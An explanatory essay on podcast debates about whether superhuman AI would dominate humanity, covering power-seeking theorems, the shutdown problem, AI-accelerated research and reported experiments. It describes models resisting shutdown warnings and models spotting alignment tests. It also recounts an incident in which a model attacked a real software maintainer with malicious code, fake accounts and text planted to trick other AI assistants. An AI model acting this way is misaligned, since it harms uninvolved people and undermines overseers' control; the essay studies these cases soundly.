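# Machine Learning Street Talk debates on whether smarter AI would dominate humanity

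## The debates and the argument they dispute

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a podcast and YouTube channel about artificial intelligence. Its host is Tim Scarfe, and its co-host is Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT. Its early episodes were mostly about technical subjects such as graph neural networks and linguistics, and in February 2022 the hosts announced that they would no longer discuss politics, which they found divisive. MLST returned to politics in 2023 and 2024 with a series of debates on whether advanced AI would displace humanity.

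Connor Leahy argued in each of these debates that smarter AI would dominate humanity unless people act to prevent it. Leahy runs Conjecture, an AI safety company, and co-founded EleutherAI, a group that trained large language models and released them for free. Machine Learning Street Talk called Leahy the main spokesperson for the AI alignment movement when it announced another debate, between him and the IBM software engineer Grady Booch. Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct fit what people want. The debaters also often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks.

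Four opponents met him:

- Joseph Jacks, on 31 May 2023, for about an hour. Jacks founded OSS Capital, a venture firm that invests in open-source software companies.
- Joscha Bach, on 19 June 2023, for about 90 minutes, in an open discussion with closing statements. Bach is a cognitive scientist and AI researcher. The host of another podcast found the conversation so short that he recorded three more hours with Bach, published as The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*.
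- George Hotz, on 3 August 2023, for about 90 minutes. Hotz became known as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, and later founded comma, which makes driver-assistance devices. Each man had ten minutes for an opening statement and used about six.
- Guillaume Verdon, for nearly three hours; the podcast version, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), came out on 3 February 2024. Verdon is a physicist who founded the computing company Extropic and posts online as "Beff Jezos". He co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that favours faster technological growth and opposes central control of AI.

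In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Munk debate on AI commentary David Foster*, Scarfe and his guest discussed a public debate on the same question and found the case for an extinction threat largely speculative. As a moderator, Scarfe mostly stayed out of the discussion. He told Hotz and Leahy that he would step in only if the fight got out of hand. About half an hour in, after long exchanges on Somalia, Chinese building sites and aircraft carriers, he stepped in to ask them to talk a little more about AI.

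### The farmer and the chickens

Hotz spoke first and began by agreeing with his opponent. He said that a person in 2020 looks much like a person in 1980, while the computers of those two years are vastly different, and that if both are plotted as lines, the lines cross. He expected machines to keep improving along a gradient, with no threshold at which they suddenly become conscious or intelligent.

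Hotz then introduced "chicken man", the owner of a chicken farm. The chickens outnumber him, but "it is unquestionable that chicken man rules". Hotz argued that he rules by intelligence rather than size, since cow man also rules cows much bigger than he is. Hotz offered this as common ground with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for warning about superintelligence, and said he agreed with Yudkowsky on everything short of bombing data centres.

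Hotz said he would be content to live among superintelligences, but he fears a person or small group having one when he does not. He argues that if governments restrict open-source AI, or let only trusted organisations have large amounts of computing power, those organisations would have the kind of power over him that a farmer has over chickens. He therefore wants the technology spread as widely as possible.

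Leahy agreed that this would be terrible. He even thought a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist would be worse than one that wiped people out while pursuing a pointless goal. But he doubted that anyone would get as far as owning a superintelligence. Unless researchers first solve some very hard technical problems, he expected a number of superintelligences to fight or bargain with one another and ignore people. He said, "By default, I wouldn't expect humans to be part of the equilibrium anymore." He gave the example of a farmer who keeps chickens because he wants chicken breasts. If the farmer finds a better way to get them, or alters himself so that he no longer needs food, he has no use for chickens. Leahy added that horses did not do well after people stopped using them for transport.

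Both men therefore accept the analogy but disagree about who the farmer is. If an AI does what its owner wants, Hotz is right to worry about owners, and a rule that leaves AI with a few trusted firms could bring about what he fears. If it doesn't, giving everyone a copy only increases the number of AIs in the farmer's position.

### Four steps

According to the capability-gap argument, AI much more intelligent than humans would gain power over them, as humans did over other animals. The exchange contains most of this argument, which has four steps.

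1. Machines will pass human intelligence.
2. They will have goals that make power useful.
3. Their intelligence will give them real-world power.
4. Neither rival AIs nor the machines' own aims will protect people.

The first step of the argument comes from Hotz's crossing lines, and the third from his farmer. The second is easy to miss because a farmer already wants something from his animals, while a machine wanting something similar needs explaining. Leahy explains it with a chess program that values queens only because they help it win. The fourth step is the lesson Hotz draws from the horses.

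The conclusion depends on all four steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Even if one of the steps is weak, AI could still be dangerous. The bad outcome Hotz himself describes could happen with a very capable machine that doesn't seek power, as long as its owner does.

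When Leahy says "by default", he means if nobody solves alignment in time. He told Hotz that a group of smart people could probably solve it in about ten years, so showing that alignment is possible doesn't contradict him. Evidence that alignment is easy, or that developers will solve it before they need it, would count against his view.

| Guest | What he grants | What he contests |
|---|---|---|
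| Bach | AGI is coming, quite possibly soon | Step 3: he thinks general intelligence comes from civilisation, not from individuals. Step 4: people and AGI could develop a shared purpose |
| Hotz | Machines will pass humans, and a single AI far ahead of everyone would get the power it wanted | Step 2, at first, though he later gives most of it up. Step 4: many AIs would hold each other in check |
| Verdon | Some technologies might deserve a ban | Step 4: he trusts competition more than central control. He also thinks it far too early to restrict AI |

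None of the three bases his argument on machines staying below human level. MLST addressed that possibility separately in *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), where Daniel Kokotajlo predicted AGI by 2028, while Gary Marcus argued that researchers had still not solved basic problems of cognition that he had worked on in 2001.

Verdon's position is the hardest of the three to identify. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who sides more with Leahy, complained in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon kept switching between a reasonable claim and a much stronger one. The e/acc manifesto, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, disclaims any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Someone who holds that view could accept all four steps of the argument and not mind the conclusion. Verdon did not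 go that far in the debate. By Mowshowitz's account, he briefly admitted that growth was not the only thing he valued for its own sake.

### Rolling the dice

Leahy relied on a different argument against Verdon, one that would apply to any sufficiently dangerous technology, but he made it late in the debate. In Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter list, "AI discussion" begins more than an hour in, after leaded petrol, hostile aliens and a hypothetical device that destroys the universe. One frustrated viewer, in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, heard no direct argument about AI risk until about two hours and forty minutes in. Leahy then said that he could not name the date or the system that would go wrong. He argued that if people keep rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, "eventually you roll death".

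The arithmetic is correct if the risk per roll never falls. With a 1% chance of catastrophe on each roll, the chance of surviving 100 rolls is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is under 1%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with each roll, the total risk stays below 2% however many rolls there are.

The viewer made this objection, writing that nobody proposes to roll forever and that people can slow down or stop when AI starts to look dangerous. He compared planning for that danger now to planning for overpopulation on Mars. A commenter replied that the universe-destroying device had been the topic all along. The device was a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which each invention is a marble drawn from an urn and a black one means ruin. The commenter argued that nobody gets a second try after a black marble, and that people who learned of a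 comet with a 10% chance of hitting Earth in a century would not wait for it to come close before acting.

Mars seems a better comparison than the comet only if AI gives plenty of warning. Verdon's view that it is "too early" depends on that warning, because waiting works only if people can tell when to stop. When Leahy asked how anyone would know, Verdon said only that the time was not now.

### What a comparison between species can show

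The chicken farm shows that a gap in intelligence can outweigh size and numbers, and that the stronger side can cage the weaker side without hating it. The fate of the weaker side then depends heavily on what the stronger side wants. There are billions of chickens because people eat them. Horses survived in smaller numbers after they stopped being useful, partly because people are fond of them. Leahy fears that a powerful AI would see no reason to bear what he calls the "aesthetic cost" of keeping humans around.

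The comparison between humans and chickens cannot establish how likely AI is to dominate humanity, because only one species has done what humans did. Humans also differ from chickens in hands, speech and the habit of handing down what they learn, as well as in brains. A lone person without tools does not rule the tigers in a forest. Leahy said that a modern human in a workshop would build far more dangerous weapons than one from 10,000 years ago, although their genes are much the same. He took this to show that better methods of thinking could make even a fairly small AI dangerous. It also suggests that a farmer owes much of his power over chickens to what earlier farmers learned. This is only limited reassurance about AI, since today's language models learn from what earlier people wrote down.

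Unlike chickens, which did not design the farmer, people also choose how to train an AI and where to run it, and can test it first. Whether they can use that head start to give it the aims they want is the alignment problem, and the comparison with chickens has no bearing on it.

Hotz stretched the analogy furthest when he said that chicken man is a problem only because there is one of him. In fact there are many chicken farmers, and the hard competition between them has done little for the chickens. Hotz answers that, unlike the chickens, who have never had a farmer on their side, he would have his own AI, but this works only if the AI really is on his side.

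### "Alignment", and how far to trust the record

Hotz said he had never understood what alignment means. Leahy offered Yudkowsky's definition, that alignment is the thing that, once solved, makes it a good idea to turn on a superintelligence. Hotz replied that this was like defining democracy as the good thing. He calls an AI aligned if it is on its owner's side, and he thought that was easy to achieve for anyone who owns the computer and writes the software. Leahy asked whether he could turn LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, into an equally good model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said no, but called that a matter of being unexploitable, which he distinguishes from alignment much as one might distinguish whether a person is able to help from whether he wants to. Leahy thought the distinction was useful but blurry, because when a system fails it can be hard to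 tell which of the two was missing.

Hotz said on the same evening that alignment is not a hard problem and that he does not believe in it at all. By the second remark, he meant that nobody can say whose values an AI should follow and that nobody can confine a stronger mind. Machine Learning Street Talk left out the first remark in its published summary and reported that Hotz thinks truly aligned AI is impossible.

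The transcripts need similar care because the software that produced them sometimes puts a line under the wrong speaker. Hotz's remark that there is only one chicken man appears under Leahy's name. So does Hotz's complaint that he still does not understand what alignment means, which somebody then copied into a list of Leahy's best quotes. The transcript also has Leahy calling the technical problem "unsolvable by any means" directly before he says that smart people could solve it in ten years. He almost certainly said that he did not think it was unsolvable. Many of the circulating quotations from the Bach debate come from a viewer's comment under Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023), and they also contain garbled phrases.

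## Whether a more intelligent machine would seek power

Near the end of their debate, Hotz and Leahy spent about five minutes on the second of the four steps, the claim that advanced machines will have goals that make power useful. Leahy said he had concrete technical reasons to expect powerful optimizers to seek power by default. An optimizer is a system that searches for actions that score well on some goal. Seeking power means acquiring resources, options or influence because they help with many different goals.

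Hotz replied that optimizers can seek power but don't by default. He thought the human desire for power came mostly from evolution, which put our ancestors through billions of years of "a constant fight to the death". AI develops under different pressures. If an AI did seek power, he thought it would most likely be because a person had given it that goal.

Leahy agreed with Hotz about people, whose power-seeking he attributed mostly to emotional rules of thumb, but he made a different argument about machines, using chess. Players count a queen as worth nine pawns. Leahy said that if he could look inside a chess program, he would expect to find some circuit that favours swapping a pawn for a queen, all else being equal, because the queen can do more. The program's goal is to win, not to own queens, but a queen keeps more ways of winning open. When Hotz said he still didn't see the connection,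 Leahy explained that being alive and having energy and resources helps with a large share of the goals a system could have, though dying might serve a few goals better.

Hotz then conceded that "a certain type of powerful optimizer seeks power" and turned to the separate question of whether it would get any. A moment later he said of his earlier objection, "I shouldn't have challenged that", and called power-seeking inevitable in an optimizer. He made one exception, saying "I don't think it's going to emerge out of GPT." GPT was the best-known family of language models, which learn by predicting text. He expected people to build some other algorithm that would give rise to power-seeking. The transcript has "barbell algorithm" here, possibly a mishearing of "RL algorithm", meaning reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results.

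Leahy's claim that a queen can do anything a pawn can do is nearly right. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a knight, which a player occasionally needs. Players also sacrifice queens to force checkmate. Chess programs do both, because a queen is useful to them only as a means of winning. The argument therefore supports a tendency to seek power, with exceptions where having less power serves the goal better. A chess program also never tries to acquire a faster computer, although one would help it win, because it can only make moves on the board. How far a system could take power-seeking depends on the actions available to it and the information it has.

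### Four outcomes

Suppose, for example, that a machine has two moves. The first leads only to outcome A, and the second lets the machine choose between B, C and D. Nobody knows what the machine wants, so let each outcome have a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the second move is the better choice three times in four. If the second move offered 99 outcomes, it would be the better choice 99 times in 100.

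The example also works without random draws. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values to the four outcomes. A has the highest value in six of them, and B, C or D has it in the other 18.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved theorems of this kind for the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. An agent moves between a finite number of states, its actions affect which state comes next, and a reward function gives each state a value. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The paper defines the power of a state as, roughly, the best result the agent can still get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the values in the four-outcome example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first move is worth 1/2 on average and the second, where the agent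 takes the best of three, is worth 3/4, so the second move seeks power in this sense.

The paper's main theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of another, with the same structure but different states, then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. "Most" is counted as it was for the 24 orders, by taking any reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. Shutdown resembles outcome A, since an agent that has shut down can't go anywhere else. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore avoids shutdown under most reward functions. The paper illustrates this with a version of Pac-Man that keeps the maze and the ghosts but drops the usual scoring. Staying away from the ghosts is still the best choice under most possible scoring rules, because death leads to one final screen, while survival leaves thousands of long-run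 outcomes open.

The result requires an agent that looks ahead. An agent that cares only about its next reward gains nothing from keeping options open, and in the paper's example it is equally likely to go either way. The result also depends on how hard the agent optimises. Leahy himself told Hotz that most people optimise for a few steps and then stop. In the four-outcome example, a machine that considers A first and accepts any outcome worth more than 1/2 will choose A half the time, so the second move's share falls from 75% to at most 50%.

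Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when they are superhuman. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that the tendency to seek power holds for a wide range of decision procedures that can be directed at different outcomes by changing a setting, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will seek power for most reward functions, but only to the extent that the trained policy actually optimises the reward it was trained on.

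### Training is not a random draw

We can infer little about a particular AI from a theorem about most reward functions unless the AI's goals resemble a random pick from all such functions. Turner and colleagues recognised this problem, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the problem his central objection to a follow-up by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár.

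Krakovna and Kramár start with an agent that behaves perfectly in every state it met in training. Training doesn't directly constrain its rewards in other states, so they treat every reward function that fits the training as equally likely. They put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. For any reward function that favours shutting down, they can swap two rewards and get an equally likely one that favours carrying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Shutdown becomes less likely as the number of ways to carry on increases.

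Thorstad replies that today's models, like people, learn general features of situations. He gives the example of a decent person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake. They have never met this situation and could steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children, but they walk away. The number of bad options hardly affects what they do, because they have learned what theft is. Similarly, he argues, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests should usually honour a new one.

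In the four-outcome example, suppose B, C and D all require the machine to ignore a request to shut down, and training has made it averse to doing so. The aversion lowers the value of each of the three by a fixed amount. If that amount is half the full range of values, the chance that the second move is better falls from 75% to about 27%. If it is the whole range, the machine never picks the second move, however many outcomes that move leads to.

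Thorstad seems right that the theorems can't give the probability that any real system would seek power. They do show what training has to overcome. The remaining dispute is whether the aversions a model learns are strong enough and carry over to situations unlike its training.

Thorstad makes a similar point about a theorem by Elliott Thornley, another philosopher. Thornley showed, under six assumptions, that an agent which prefers what would happen if it stayed on will try to stop people pressing its off button. One assumption is that the agent has no preference about whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. Thorstad replies that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something is about to go badly wrong, so an agent that cares about people would have reason to comply, and might dislike disobeying them anyway. He says that anyone who expects the agent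 not to care needs to argue for that. This is a fair criticism of the proof, but it is less reassuring to somebody deciding whether to switch on a very capable system, who would want positive evidence that it does care.

### Whether machines have goals at all

Some people would reject the chess argument earlier, because they doubt that a machine has goals. One version of this view is that a goal is a description an observer applies. For example, saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees is a convenient way to predict what it does, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. But somebody who wanted a warm room would also shut an open window, and a thermostat never will. Leahy's argument depends on systems that would take such extra steps, and calling a system an optimizer doesn't establish that it would. Thorstad also points out that philosophers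 dispute whether goal maximisation is a good model of AI systems.

Another version of the objection is that only a living thing can have real goals. An organism has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies, so things can go well or badly for it. A program has no such stake, because someone else pays for its electricity and turning it off leaves the file as it was. Hotz's remark about evolution is similar, although he was talking about the desire for power, not goals in general.

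The usual reply is that harm doesn't depend on whether the goals are real, just as a chess program can win without wanting to. If a system reliably finds ways round obstacles to some result, it poses the same problem for people in its way whether or not it wants that result. A language model could also pick up the habits of living things, since it learns from what people have written. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which AI models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing a human instinct to protect others. If so, evolution could shape AI indirectly, which weakens Hotz's first reply to Leahy.

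This reply rebuts the claim that a machine without real goals must be harmless, but the objection still has some force as a warning about prediction. A description that fits what a model did on one task may fail on the next, and an AI that takes over from humanity would presumably have to pursue something fairly consistently for a long time. Experiments can test whether models do this.

### Models that carried on after a shutdown warning

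The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour. As Thorstad describes the study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

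When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

The main criticism is that the set-up produced the behaviour. The experimenters had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and found a misguided attempt to finish the job. The resistance disappeared when the prompt said clearly that shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared in three leading models when the team told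 them they had to shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to survive ought to have resisted harder after hearing that. Palisade's researchers don't claim that the models were trying to survive, and largely agree that a drive to complete the task was responsible.

The criticism works against headlines about AI that fears death, but Leahy's argument doesn't depend on such a fear. He argues that a system avoids being turned off because it can't finish its task otherwise, just as a chess program protects its queen, and the Palisade models seem to have done roughly that. They also stopped when the prompt made it clear that people wanted them to, which is what Thorstad would expect. None of them could have done serious damage by solving another maths problem, so the study provides little evidence about cases where the stakes are high.

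### The attack on a software maintainer

A more serious case arose by accident during a "capture the flag" exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Each model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. The models had access to the real internet, and the testers had turned off some safety filters. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs across several models. Nine of the ten came from 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

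In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

Nobody had given Mythos 5 the goal of having fake accounts or influence over a stranger. These were useful for getting the data, much as queens are useful for winning at chess. This power was small and short-lived, and nothing in the incident suggests that the model sought more of it once the exercise was over. Still, it got around an obstacle in a way that its testers had not intended and that involved a real person.

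Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the simulation, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and separately asked it about the situation.

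When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope once about four additions had been made. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in three of 25 runs. They also found that it gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons they found favoured carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was finishing the task, though they say their evidence about the cause is indirect.

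This complicates Thorstad's snake example. Mythos 5 could recognise the new situation as harmful, so the knowledge did carry over, but the model often failed to act on it in the middle of a long task. The result also bears on Hotz's exception for GPT, because Mythos 5 is a descendant of the text predictors he had in mind, and developers now train such models further to complete tasks. Hotz may have been right both that predicting text alone wouldn't produce this behaviour and that people would build something that did.

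Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. In each, a model received a hacking task with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic makes the Opus and Mythos models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
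|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The models' reasons, in the right-hand column, matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but mostly because it saw practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might have attempted one. Opus 5.5 never attempted one either, and it usually gave a better reason.

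As with the shutdown study, one can object that the set-up invited the behaviour, since the researchers told the models to hack something, described a string of failures and left open a route through an outsider. The results are not evidence about other kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do to real people. The original incident is a partial answer to this objection, because the maintainer there was real.

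The low attack rates for newer Anthropic models could make them look safer than they are. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. Its successors did so much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made its models safer or the models had become better at recognising the test.

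## Whether intelligence is enough to gain power

After conceding that some optimizers seek power, Hotz asked whether they would get it. He gave himself as an example of one that fails, because "there's people at every corner trying to thwart me". Leahy replied that he would expect Hotz to succeed if Hotz were a hundred times smarter.

Neither man explained what a hundred times smarter would mean, and intelligence has no unit that would give the figure an exact meaning. Among people, intelligence is a poor predictor of power. But Leahy had in mind a gap more like the one between species, so Hotz's career is weak evidence either way. Leahy still needs to explain how thinking would give an AI control over money, machines and people, and several guests on the programme doubted that it would.

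### Intelligence outside the head

Bach argued that general intelligence emerges from civilisation, not from individuals. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, he thinks biology prevents people from reaching a high level of general intelligence on their own. Someone who grew up alone on an island would be unlikely to work out long division, let alone build a radio. If Bach is right, a machine that is smarter than any one person has not yet matched the civilisation that gives humans their power.

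Leahy accepted the premise and told Bach that people underestimate "how much of intelligence is not in the brain". He said the rest is in tools, culture, social networks and the environment.

Research on cultural evolution supports both men on this. Henrich (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over generations, not from raw brainpower. Larger, more diverse and better connected networks of minds innovate faster, and the ideas they produce, such as counting systems and fractions, make each member cleverer. The description of the podcast interview *Joseph Henrich* gives the example of marooned European explorers, who regularly starved where foragers had thrived for thousands of years.

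When Leahy compared modern humans with ancient ones, Hotz objected that very few modern people have access to science. He said he would bet on an average man from 20,000 years ago "who knows how to live in the woods" over an average modern one. Leahy agreed, and the starving explorers suggest that both were right. But the ancient man would win with skills his band had taught him, so the bet compares two cultures in a setting that suits one of them. The modern man would have the advantage in a workshop with a good library.

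An AI confined to one computer, with no access to anyone else's knowledge, would be worse off than the explorers. But if an AI has learned from human writing, can use human tools and runs as thousands of copies, the copies can divide up a problem and share what they find, so they might form the kind of large, well-connected network that Henrich describes.

Copies of one model would be less diverse than a group of people, though. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of a model have the same 60% chance but all make the same mistakes, the vote will be right only 60% of the time. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because the same model can give different answers on different attempts.

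AI has already drawn heavily on what people wrote down. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes AI taking 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. He attributes much of AI's progress in mathematics to persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He also cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

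Those models still work inside a human company, using chips and electricity that people supply. An AI that pushed humanity aside before it could run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. Bach's point is therefore some reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that waits, or that persuades people to keep supplying it.

### Bodies and missing abilities

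In their July 2023 commentary on the Munk debate, Scarfe and David Foster said that AI still lacked emotion, common sense and embodiment, meaning a body that senses and acts in the physical world. People take the lack of a body to mean either that AI can't become generally intelligent or that it can't affect the world much.

The argument about general intelligence is that people learn what "heavy" or "fragile" means by handling things, while a language model gets only the words. Today's models do have odd gaps. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says they are still worse than humans at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job, and people master unfamiliar video games much faster than AI.

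These gaps show that AI is not yet general, but the lack of a body doesn't obviously explain them, since video editors work at a computer. Patel instead blames the models' weak ability to learn. Success in mathematics doesn't refute the argument for embodiment either, because advanced mathematics has about as little to do with handling objects as any kind of thinking. It does show that AI can reach the top of a difficult field while lacking abilities that seem basic in people. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway.

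An AI with the right abilities might therefore become powerful before it becomes general. It may not need emotions to do so. Lacking them could matter if a machine without feelings would never want anything, which is a version of the objection about real goals. Otherwise, a system that can plan but feels no sympathy sounds more worrying than one that feels it.

The claim that a bodiless AI can't affect the world is much weaker. Generals and investors do most of their work by giving instructions, and software can also pay people to do physical work. Mythos 5 had no body when it attacked a software project and pressured its maintainer. Hotz himself worried about AI that manipulates people and wanted his own AI to protect him from it.

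A body would mainly let AI do physical work without relying on people, but robots don't yet give it much of that independence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports researcher Ege Erdil's prediction that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Even if he is right, a robot that folds laundry is far less capable than one that can maintain a power station. For now, an AI seeking power over the physical world would need a great many people to help it, knowingly or not.

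### Twenty doublings

How long that remains true depends on how fast AI improves. In a hard takeoff, AI would go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman too fast for others to respond. When Hotz asked Leahy whether he expected one, Leahy said he didn't know and couldn't rule it out, though it was not his main scenario. He could imagine an algorithm so much better than today's that human-level AI would run on a mobile phone. Researchers might have missed it, and an AI might find it.

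Hotz doubted this because software and hardware have improved at similar speeds, which he said was visible in algorithms for factoring numbers. He could believe in a tenfold improvement, but a millionfold one would shock him. He also thought that discoveries take years to scale up, which he said he had learned from running a company. Even a new superconductor, he said, would need about ten years to reach mass production.

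The gap between these two figures is large. A tenfold gain takes a little over three doublings, and a millionfold gain takes about 20. At one doubling a year, that is the difference between just over three years and about 20 years, which would leave a lot of time to respond. But the pace may not stay constant. AI that helps with AI research could make each doubling faster than the last, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Or progress could slow as researchers use up the easy ideas. If the first doubling takes a year, small differences in the trend matter a great deal:

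| Time for each later doubling | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|
| 10% longer than the one before | About 57 years |
| The same | 20 years |
| 10% shorter than the one before | About 9 years |
| Half as long as the one before | Just under 2 years |

Hotz's point about scaling up applies better to superconductors than to software. A new material needs factories, while a better algorithm can run on computers that already exist. Leahy asked him to imagine a small computer running a mind as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's. Someone with a thousand such computers has a thousand von Neumanns, and if they make the software ten times more efficient, the same computers can do the work of 10,000.

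That calculation gives the number of minds, not how much they would get done. If a tenth of a research project consists of steps that have to happen one after another, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, a thousand researchers will complete it less than ten times faster than one.

Patel gives a real example of researchers missing an algorithm. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that somebody could have invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, two years before it appeared in 2017. This is a milder case of what Leahy fears, since the delay was only two years and the gain was far less than a millionfold.

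Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did, mostly because researchers had found better ways to filter data and generate it artificially. This fits Hotz's expectation of many moderate gains. But AI could take over the work of filtering data, so progress could speed up a lot without anyone finding Leahy's algorithm.

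### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI research there was accelerating, and published its findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

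There are good reasons for caution about the figure. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and it mostly reflects tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Doubling the pace once would shorten Hotz's 20 years to ten, which is not a hard takeoff. The faster scenarios in the table require the pace to keep rising, and one year of data can't show whether it will.

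Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. As Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code in October, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment.

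The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help a lot in this way without changing the trend if research is also getting harder.

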